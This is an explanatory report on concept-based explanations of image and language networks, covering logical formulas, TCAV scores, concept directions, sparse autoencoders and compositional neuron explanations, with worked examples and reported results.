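# Explaining neural network decisions with concepts: logical formulas and linear directions

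## What a concept-based explanation is and how it can be judged

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties that people can name, such as stripes, wheels or fur. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, and it usually aims to find out which properties of a picture the output depends on. For instance, a hospital might want to know whether a network that labels skin lesions responds to the lesion or to the ruler that a doctor laid beside it.

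A concept, in this literature, is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines it similarly, as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning humans set. Because the concepts come from people, it is an open question in each case whether anything inside the network corresponds to them. Researchers write these explanations in two forms. One gives each concept a number for how strongly the output responds to it. The other turns each concept into a statement that is true or false of a given picture, and joins the statements into a formula with AND, OR and NOT.

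### Activations, encoder and head

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and each position in this list of activations is a unit, or neuron. Together the activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Researchers look for concepts in this space.

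A neural network can be split after any layer into an encoder g and a head h. The encoder turns the input x into activations, and the head turns the activations into one output per class, so the whole network is f(x) = h(g(x)). *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) examines ResNet18, a standard image network, with ten classes such as truck, frog and deer. Its encoder reduces each picture to 512 activations. Its head is one linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. Any information the encoder extracts about wheels can therefore affect the prediction "truck" only through those 512 numbers.

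Researchers choose the layer at which they cut the network, and this choice can change the result. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) cut the same network at two layers and got opposite answers about whether one concept raised or lowered a class output. Researchers therefore have to state which layer an explanation in terms of activations uses.

None of the 512 numbers has a label. To connect them to concepts, a researcher runs the trained network on a probe dataset, a set of examples with concept labels, and records what it does. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that the probe dataset is typically not the training data, and that people have mostly picked whichever datasets had concept labels. The most common one, Broden, combines four image collections and has labels for more than 1,190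 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice with the same method, using two different subsets of Broden. The top concepts for the class "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with one subset, but were plaything and road with the other.

### From pixels to concepts

The older way to explain an image classifier is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours each pixel by its importance to the output. A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) show a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". The heat map gives no clue to the mistake. Their concept-based method pointed to "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and to "ski pants", which people wear when they shovel snow. This diagnosis might still be wrong, but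 somebody can check it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a starker example, a picture of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Some evidence also comes from an experiment with people, described in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022). It used captioned pictures, such as a cab with the word "cab" underneath. One network relied on the object and another on the caption, and 50 people had to work out which was which. With heat maps, 52% got it right, about the same as guessing, while almost everyone did with concept scores. The task favoured concept scores, though, because the experimenters already knew which two concepts to score.

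Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still make this complaint about heat maps in *ConEx*. They respond by drawing a separate heat map for each concept, which shows both the location and the property. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, make a different objection, which is the main argument for formulas: importance scores of any kind rank features but do not explain how the network combines them.

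### One class, two explanations

The running example comes from Elements, an artificial dataset of simple objects built by Nicolson and colleagues. In its standard version, each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures (solid, spotted or striped). The label for one class, "striped triangle", depends only on stripes and triangles, so anyone testing an explanation method knows the right explanation beforehand. The original pictures hold four objects each, so a picture with a striped square and a solid triangle contains both stripes and a triangle but no striped triangle. To avoid this complication, the running example assumes one object per picture.

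An explanation by scores might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Score for "striped triangle" |
|---|---|
| striped | 0.98 |
| triangle | 0.96 |
| red | 0.51 |
| square | 0.04 |

Each number is a TCAV score, the share of the class's pictures for which a small step along the concept's direction in activation space raises the class output. The direction, called a concept activation vector, is fitted from labelled examples. Random directions usually score about 0.5, so 0.51 for red means colour makes no difference. Square scores low because a shape cannot be both a square and a triangle. Nicolson and colleagues got roughly this pattern from a real network when every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, with high scores across multiple layers only for stripes and triangle.

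The explanation by formula is shorter:

striped(x) AND triangle(x)

Here x is a picture, and striped(x) is a concept predicate, a statement that is either true or false of that picture.

### Truth tables and disjunctive normal form

AND, OR and NOT have exact meanings, which a truth table sets out by listing every combination of truth values the predicates can take.

| striped | triangle | striped AND triangle | striped OR triangle | NOT striped |
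|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

OR is inclusive, so it also holds when both parts hold. A literal is a predicate or its negation, such as triangle or NOT triangle. A formula's length is usually its number of literals, which is two in the running example.

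A formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF) when it is an OR of ANDs of literals. NOT may stand only directly in front of a predicate, so NOT (striped AND triangle) is not in DNF, while (NOT striped) OR (NOT triangle), which has the same truth table, is. Any truth table with at least one true row converts to DNF mechanically. For each true row, write an AND that contains every predicate that is true in the row and the negation of every predicate that is false. Then join these ANDs with OR. Suppose a class contains the objects that are striped or triangular but not both. The two middle rows are true, and the recipe gives

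(striped AND NOT triangle) OR (NOT striped AND triangle)

The recipe often produces a longer formula than necessary. For the column "striped OR triangle", it gives three ANDs and six literals, where two literals would be enough, though standard algorithms can shorten the result. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) notes that a formula may also be much simpler in the opposite arrangement, an AND of ORs. DNF has the advantage that it reads as a list of rules, in which each AND is enough on its own to put an object in the class.

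Barbiero and colleagues extract a formula from a network by building a table from data. They run examples through a network whose inputs are concepts, round the concept values and the output to true or false, and record each example as a row. The table can repeat some rows and lack others, and with many concepts it will lack most possible rows. Elements has 14 concepts (six colours, five shapes, three textures), so a complete table has 2^14 = 16,384 rows, but a single object can have only 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 combinations of properties. The data don't constrain the other rows, so several quite different formulas may fit equally well.

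### One input, a class, a unit

An explanation can cover a single picture or a whole class. Suppose the table's only concepts are striped, triangle and red. For a red striped triangle, Barbiero and colleagues' method explains the output by its row of the table, striped AND triangle AND red. For a blue striped triangle, the explanation is striped AND triangle AND NOT red. The explanation of the class is the OR of these two formulas, which simplifies to striped AND triangle because the class output is the same whether or not the object is red. A formula for one picture may therefore mention properties that are irrelevant to the class. Concept scores can also cover a picture or a class. The score for one picture is the slope of the class output along the concept's direction, and the score for a class is the share of pictures on which that slope is positive.

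Explanations also differ in which part of the network they describe. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, give the example (water OR river) AND NOT blue, a formula for the image content to which one filter responds (a filter counts here as a unit in the wider sense). Such formulas, called compositional explanations, describe when a unit is active but not what the head does with its activation. If a unit matched "striped" perfectly but the head gave it a weight of zero, its formula would describe the unit correctly but be irrelevant to every decision. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead explain a decision by writing a network's output "bedroom" for one picture as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

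### Fidelity and faithfulness

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that papers measuring the quality of explanations use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They treat "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as synonyms, but this report distinguishes them because an explanation can have one without the other.

Fidelity is the rate at which an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the network:

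fidelity = inputs on which explanation and network agree / all inputs tested

Fidelity is measured against the network's output, not the correct label. If the network wrongly puts striped squares in the class, a formula with perfect fidelity makes the same mistake. A formula gives a prediction directly, but a list of scores needs an extra step before anyone can measure its fidelity. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes one such step, which is to show people the input and the explanation and ask them to guess the network's output.

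Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation describes what the network actually uses. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as how accurately the explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it more exactly, as the extent to which the intermediate values an explanation computes match the network's activations at each layer. Producing the same outputs by a different procedure does not make an explanation faithful under this definition.

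Suppose that the network's output for "striped triangle" depends on texture and shape and not at all on colour. Suppose also that in the test pictures every triangle is red and nothing else is, which is how Nicolson and colleagues set up one version of Elements. Two formulas compete:

| Object | Network | striped AND triangle | striped AND red |
|---|---|---|---|
| red striped triangle | yes | yes | yes |
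| red solid triangle | no | no | no |
| blue striped square | no | no | no |
| green spotted circle | no | no | no |
| *not in the test set:* blue striped triangle | yes | yes | **no** |

Both formulas have a fidelity of 100% on the test set, but one of them includes a concept that plays no part in the network's computation. A single picture of a blue striped triangle is enough to distinguish the two formulas, while ten thousand more pictures like those in the test set would not be.

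Rudin describes the same problem in models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models depend explicitly on age and criminal history and not on race, but race correlates with both in the data. A rule that mentions race could therefore match a model's predictions fairly well and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

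Concept scores can be misleading in a similar way. Nicolson and colleagues used another version of Elements in which all red objects were triangles, but triangles also came in other colours. They found a high score for red in the class "striped triangle". Yet the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not use red at all.

Researchers have no direct measure of faithfulness, only indirect tests that each rest on their own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people whether an explanation looks right, because a person who could tell would not need the explanation. Such a question measures plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it approximates the network and so loses information, and they prefer to grade faithfulness by degree rather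 than pass or fail a method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that the results of indirect tests can vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is how well a reader can understand and use an explanation. Rudin doubts that one definition of it could serve every field. Subhash and colleagues discuss complexity, the mental effort an explanation demands of a reader, and observe that the formulas for it in practice measure the explanation's size. For a logical formula, size is the number of literals.

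The count does separate some cases that fidelity cannot. On all 90 possible objects in Elements, striped AND triangle has the same truth value as

NOT solid AND NOT spotted AND NOT square AND NOT circle AND NOT plus AND NOT cross

Few people would prefer to read the six-literal version, but it could be the more faithful of the two if the network identifies triangles by ruling out the other shapes. This is plausible, because Nicolson and colleagues found that the direction for red also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

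## Concept directions and the TCAV score

The scores in the running example come from Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV works on a trained network without changing its weights. The analyst defines the concept with example pictures, so the training data doesn't need labels for it.

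### From examples to a score

The analyst first collects one set of pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and a second set of random pictures. The sets can be small. With 30 search-engine pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

Next, the analyst runs both sets through the encoder g and fits a linear classifier to the activations. The classifier consists of a vector v and a constant b, chosen so that v · a + b is positive when the activation a comes from a striped picture and negative otherwise. (The dot product v · a is the sum of the products of matching entries.) The points where v · a + b equals zero form a flat boundary. The vector v is normal (perpendicular) to this boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to length 1, v is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The classifier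 rarely separates the two sets perfectly, and Nicolson and colleagues give its usual accuracy as 80–95%.

The third step measures how the output hₖ for class k reacts when the activations of a picture x move a tiny distance ε along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(g(x) + εv) − hₖ(g(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v

This is a directional derivative. The gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the output changes with each activation, and its dot product with v gives the rate of change along the concept direction. The TCAV score is then a simple count:

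TCAV = pictures of class k with S(x) > 0 / all pictures of class k

The last step is a significance test, because any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce some direction. Kim and colleagues refit the CAV against fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. Other researchers compare the scores with those of random directions. The test does catch errors. For example, "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer but failed the test.

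The analyst can also replace the random pictures with pictures of rival concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures. The direction then runs from those textures towards stripes, so the score is a comparison between stripes and those textures.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units, so each picture is a point (a₁, a₂). Two striped pictures have activations (5, 4) and (5, 5), and two random pictures have (1, 1) and (1, 0). A support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifier for this job, puts the boundary where the gap to the nearest points on both sides is widest. The nearest pair is (5, 4) and (1, 1), so the normal vector is their difference, (4, 3). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the CAV v = (0.8, 0.6).

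Now take an invented head with the class output h(a) = 6a₂ − a₁². Its gradient is (−2a₁, 6), and so S = 0.8 × (−2a₁) + 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 − 1.6a₁. For five pictures of the class, this gives:

| Activations | Gradient | S | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (0, 6) | 3.6 | yes |
| (1, 4) | (−2, 6) | 2.0 | yes |
| (2, 5) | (−4, 6) | 0.4 | yes |
| (2.5, 4) | (−5, 6) | −0.4 | no |
| (4, 6) | (−8, 6) | −2.8 | no |

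Three of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

### What the score means

A TCAV score describes only the effect of a very small step. The third picture in the table has an output of 26. A step of length 0.1 raises it to about 26.03. A step of length 1 lowers it to 25.76, but the picture still counts in favour of stripes.

The score does not show that the concept is present, because the slope exists at every picture, striped or not. The five pictures above were not checked for stripes. The number to use for detecting the concept is the classifier's output, v · a + b. A high score also doesn't show that the concept is necessary or sufficient for the class. Other properties may be enough to put a stripeless picture in the class, and a step in the concept direction may raise a rival class's output by more, or raise this one by too little to change the prediction. The count uses only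 the sign of S, so slopes of 3.6 and 0.4 weigh the same. In the running example, scores of 0.98 for striped and 0.96 for triangle are therefore no evidence that stripes matter more than shape.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the score can only be 0 or 1 at a layer where the head is linear, as it is in the ResNet18 network described earlier. If hₖ(a) = w · a + c, the gradient is w at every picture, so S = w · v for all of them, and either every picture counts or none does. A score of 1 at such a layer shows that w · v is positive but not how large it is.

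Within these limits, some evidence suggests that the scores reflect what a network uses. In the experiment with captioned pictures, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captions of varying reliability, then removed the captions and measured accuracy. A network that stays accurate without captions must have learned from the picture itself. For cucumbers, the score of the picture concept rose with this accuracy, and for cabs both were high throughout. They also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease had a fairly high score for the "mild" grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The score gives a doctor a useful clue about this error, but the caption experiment is better evidence because its scores could be compared with something close to the right answer.

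### Other ways to find a direction

The simplest alternative to using an SVM to find v is to subtract the mean activation of the random pictures from the mean activation of the concept pictures. In the two-dimensional example, the concept mean is (5, 4.5) and the random mean is (1, 0.5). Their difference is (4, 4), which scales to a unit vector of about (0.71, 0.71). With this v, the fourth picture's slope becomes positive and the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the network and the pictures are the same.

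Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, use a close variant:

v ∝ mean of concept activations − mean of all activations

The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so this vector points the same way as the difference of means and differs only in length. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) derives the scaling factor, which is the random pictures' share of all the examples. Because this factor is positive, it doesn't change the sign of S, and the two methods give identical TCAV scores on the same pictures. With yes-or-no labels, the vectors called PatternCAV and SignalCAV in the literature also have this direction.

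FastCAV adds a justification and a large set of measurements. It was 46.4 times faster than the SVM on average and 63.6 times faster at best. For the network ResNet50, one CAV took 1.1 seconds instead of 135. The classifiers were about equally accurate (0.89 against 0.87 on ResNet50). The two methods' directions had an average cosine similarity between 0.81 and 0.90 across networks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the directions coincide exactly under strong assumptions, including that both groups of activations spread equally in all directions. They recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice the number in the dumbbell test.

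FastCAV directions were more repeatable than SVM directions. When the ResNet50 directions were refitted against 30 different random sets, the SVM directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with each other, compared with 0.82 for FastCAV. An SVM boundary depends on the examples nearest to it, which change with each random set, whereas the mean that FastCAV uses hardly changes.

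A vision-language model can supply a direction without example pictures. Such a model learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so its text encoder turns the word "striped" into a vector in a shared space. A separately fitted map converts this vector to one in the activation space of the network under study. This avoids collecting example pictures, but an error in the text vector or the map can make the explanation wrong. Elisha and colleagues instead use words only to find the examples. Their method generates likely attributes for a class, has a segmentation model mark them in pictures, and computes a difference of means from the marked regions, so the direction still comes from the network's own activations.

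Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reverse the order used in TCAV by finding directions first and naming them later. An SAE is a small network that converts an activation vector a into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds a from them. Each latent is σ(w · a + b), where w is that latent's direction and σ sets low values to zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many latents at once, in the hope that each latent will represent one concept. The SAE learns without labels. Afterwards, a language model usually examines the inputs that activate a latent and writes a description of it.

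### How well the directions detect concepts

The largest comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested 500 concepts on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model, with 144 labelled training examples and about 72 test examples per concept. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). It also measured steering by adding the direction to the activations and grading from 0 to 2 how well the model's text then expressed the concept while remaining fluent and on task.

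| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, no activations | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Supervised directions detect concepts clearly better than the SAE, but much of the SAE's deficit comes from its labels. The same SAE's score rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when labelled examples are used to choose the latent, though the method is then no longer unsupervised. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to be about single words. The whole column calls for caution, because a language model wrote the test texts to order, and word counts, which use nothing from inside the network, do nearly as well on them as the best directions.

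The steering column may matter more for TCAV, because TCAV takes a direction fitted to recognise a concept and computes how the output changes along it. The linear classifier and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. A direction can therefore be excellent for recognising a concept but poor for changing the output in the matching way.

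Later work has narrowed the gap in steering more than in detection. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the latents, which brought SAE steering on AxBench close to the level of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. On detection, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to distrust good results. In one setting, where a classifier could use the best few latents for each concept, an SAE with decoder weights frozen at random values scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that an apparent SAE advantage in one study shrank when the ordinary classifiers were given a better way to combine information across a text.

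The pattern also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a supervised classifier that predicted one concept, the error in a particle's reconstructed direction, with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single SAE latent passed validation for it. The classifier was trained on labels and could combine all 256 activations. So for a concept that the analyst can already name and give examples of, the supervised direction works better and takes fewer resources. SAEs, however, may find concepts that nobody thought to test.

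### Why the scores are unstable

A CAV fitted to a finite sample is a little off, so every slope S is a little off too. More examples shrink the error, but they do not always steady the score. Schnoor and colleagues model the slope at one picture as a normal random variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the number of examples behind the CAV. The picture counts as positive with probability

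p = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The variance of this yes-or-no vote is p(1 − p). If the concept really has an effect, p approaches 0 or 1 as N grows and the variance disappears. If the concept is neutral, μ = 0, then p = 1/2 and the variance is 1/4 whether the analyst has forty examples or forty million. The slope gets ever closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin flip.

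The usual remedy is to divide the examples into s batches, fit a CAV to each and average the scores. This reduces the variance, but each CAV is fitted to fewer examples. Suppose √N μ/σ = 2, so that a CAV fitted to all the examples gives the right sign 97.7% of the time. With four batches, each CAV gives the right sign only 84.1% of the time, and the expected score moves towards 0.5.

α-TCAV, from May 2026, replaces the yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), which is close to 0 or 1 for a steep slope and close to 1/2 for a slope near zero. A very large α brings back the original count. With α = √N/σ, the vote equals the probability that the true slope is positive, given the measured one and no prior opinion. If the noise in the two-dimensional example had a standard deviation of 0.8, the slopes 0.4 and −0.4 would contribute 0.69 and 0.31, while the slope of 2.0 would still contribute 0.99. Another choice,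 α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, gives the same average as the batch method with a single CAV, and for a neutral concept it cuts the variance by about a third.

Schnoor and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the examples per setting. The batch-matching version had the lowest variance of the four methods, and the ranking of concepts hardly changed. But reference directions computed from all pictures pooled sometimes gave considerably different scores from those computed from comparisons within each species. A smoother vote reduces the noise around a direction but does not help if the direction partly encodes the species instead of the attribute.

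E-TCAV, also from May 2026, attributes most of the variation in scores to the SVM. One test uses a network that sorts faces into blonde and non-blonde, with "necktie" as the concept. At the last convolutional block of an Inception-v3 network, 30 SVM directions gave an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which matches 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0. Only averaging and a weighted sum come after this block, so the head is linear and each direction either raises the output for every picture or lowers it for every picture. The difference of means gave a score of 1 every time.

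Using the difference of means lowered the average standard deviation in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet50 on skin lesions, the average fell from 0.268 to 0.111. This fits the analysis behind α-TCAV, since a steadier direction leaves less noise for the count to magnify. But a steadier direction would not stabilize the score of a truly neutral concept, and it can still be the wrong direction.

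E-TCAV also reduced running time by 13% to 32%. For layers near the end of the network, Aslam and colleagues propose substituting the score from the layer just before the linear head, which takes one dot product and no gradients. This shortcut discards information, because its scores are always 0 or 1. They measured agreement between two layers as 1 minus the difference in their scores. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers, but layers further apart often disagreed. The advice on directions did not always hold for ImageNet, the largest of their image datasets. The SVM's scores often agreed better across layers there, and they recommend the SVM for such cases.

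### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. The strong version is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way.

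The strong version has clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some represent the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for current language models. TCAV may give no sign of trouble when a concept lies on a circle. A flat boundary can separate Monday from the other six days, so the classifier would be accurate, but a long step along the boundary's normal vector leaves the circle and reaches activations that represent no day. No flat boundary can separate "Monday or Thursday" from the other days. Some methods avoid the problem by representing a concept as a region of activation space.

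The weak version has plenty of support. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, refusal and truthfulness in language models, and moving the activations along them changes the models' behaviour accordingly. But much depends on how one defines the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers applied to the activations classified the piece on a square as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the pieces as "mine" and "yours" raised the accuracy to 99%. A failed search for a direction may therefore mean only that the analyst chose the wrong labels.

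A layer can represent more concepts than it has activations, because their directions need not be exactly at right angles. With 512 activations, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be almost at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear function must be able to read each one out. The directions then overlap somewhat, and the data can also cause a CAV to be entangled with other concepts.

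Nearly all the cases in the survey are language models, so they only indirectly support a direction for "striped" in an image classifier. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version, as usually stated, can hardly be refuted because it covers only "some" features, and any counterexample can be treated as one of the others. They propose testing one claim at a time, for a fixed model, layer, feature and dataset, and separating two questions: whether a linear function can read the feature from the activations, and whether the network uses the feature to produce the output. In TCAV, the CAV classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures provides evidence on the first question. By their definition, answering the second requires changing the activations and observing the corresponding change in the output, which a slope predicts only for very small steps.

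## Formulas that describe what a neuron responds to

Much of the work on formulas began by trying to describe what activates a single neuron, whereas a concept direction usually draws on all the neurons in a layer. This work builds on Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. The method labels each neuron with the one concept whose location in the images best matches where the neuron fires.

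### Network Dissection and IoU

In a convolutional layer, the main kind of layer in these image networks, the same weights apply at every position in the picture. A unit therefore produces a grid of activations for each picture instead of one number. Network Dissection enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, which gives every pixel an activation, and counts the neuron as firing wherever the activation exceeds a threshold. The probe dataset supplies a mask for each concept, which marks the pixels that people labelled as water, say, or as a tennis court. The method compares the two sets of pixels by their intersection over union (IoU):

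IoU = pixels where the neuron fires and the concept is present / pixels where at least one of these is true

The IoU is 1 when the two sets match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap at all. Suppose the whole probe dataset were a single row of ten pixels:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *neuron fires* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
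| water | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0/8 = 0 |
| water AND NOT blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Network Dissection can choose only among the three single concepts, so it would label this neuron "water", even though the neuron does not fire on the blue water at pixels 5 and 6. The formulas in the last two rows fit better, but no formula over these concepts can reach 1, because pixels 4 and 10 have no labels and the neuron fires at only one of them.

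### Building longer formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU but replaced the single label with a formula. They studied all 512 units in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used pictures from the Broden collection, labelled with 1,105 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. The last formula in the table is the one they give for unit 483.

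Each neuron's threshold is set so that the neuron fires on 0.5% of all pixels in the probe dataset. This limits the IoU it can reach with larger concepts. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, the IoU can be at most 0.1, even if the neuron fires only on that concept, because it can fill only a tenth of the concept's area.

Mu and Andreas could not try every formula, so they used beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of these with every other concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, scores the results and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. If the search kept only one candidate in the ten-pixel example, it would start with water (0.33), go on to water AND NOT blue (0.50) and finish with (water AND NOT blue) OR river (0.60).

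The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%, and the gains became small beyond that length. Some increase was certain, because raising the maximum length only adds candidate formulas. Individual neurons are better evidence for the method. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17. It joins bullring, pitch, volleyball court, baseball field, tennis court and several similar places with OR, then excludes football fields and railings. The unit detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single word in the vocabulary.

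Longer formulas also distinguish neurons that get the same label from Network Dissection. With single concepts, 15 neurons had the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one neuron. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the neurons are specialised, but the evidence is weak, because even two very similar neurons would rarely get the same three concepts from a list of 1,105.

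A long OR might describe one general idea, as with the sports fields, or a collection of unrelated things. Mu and Andreas examined 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand to find out how common each case is. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas whose words plainly belong together, such as kinds of tower. Another 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

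The other 28 had formulas that make sense only alongside the pictures. One is cradle OR autobus OR fire escape. All three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Because a neuron can respond to a simple feature and still have a confusing formula, a reader who saw only the formulas would count more than 31% of the neurons as mixed.

### Neurons with good formulas can be bad neurons

Mu and Andreas also explained a network for natural language inference. The network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly the presence of particular words and parts of speech in either sentence, along with how many words the sentences share. A neuron fires for a whole pair of sentences, rather than for individual pixels, when its activation is above zero.

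Many of these neurons implement crude shortcuts. One fires mainly when the word "man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and pushes the output towards "contradiction". Another responds to "nobody" in the hypothesis, and a third to a large overlap between the two sentences.

Mu and Andreas then measured each network's accuracy on the inputs that make each neuron fire. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network the correlation was −0.60, so the better a formula described a neuron, the worse the network tended to do when that neuron was active. They attribute the difference to the concepts in the formulas. Objects and colours are reasonable evidence about a scene, but a rule about single words is too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A neuron that such a rule describes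 well is probably relying on an accidental pattern in the training data. A high IoU therefore shows that a neuron is easy to describe in the chosen vocabulary, but people still have to decide whether what the formula describes is a good basis for the output.

### Changing a prediction by hand

An IoU only measures how well a neuron and a formula match on existing pictures. Mu and Andreas also used formulas to predict how an edit would change the output. The neurons they studied sit just before the final class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that class's score. They looked for neurons with a large weight and a suspicious formula, then edited an input to switch the neuron on or off.

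One neuron that contributes to the class "swimming hole" fires for water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto". A neuron that contributes to "clean room", a sterile laboratory, also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". In a test of the language network, the premise described three women preparing a meal. When the hypothesis was changed from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network predicted a contradiction, although the premise neither entails nor contradicts the new hypothesis.

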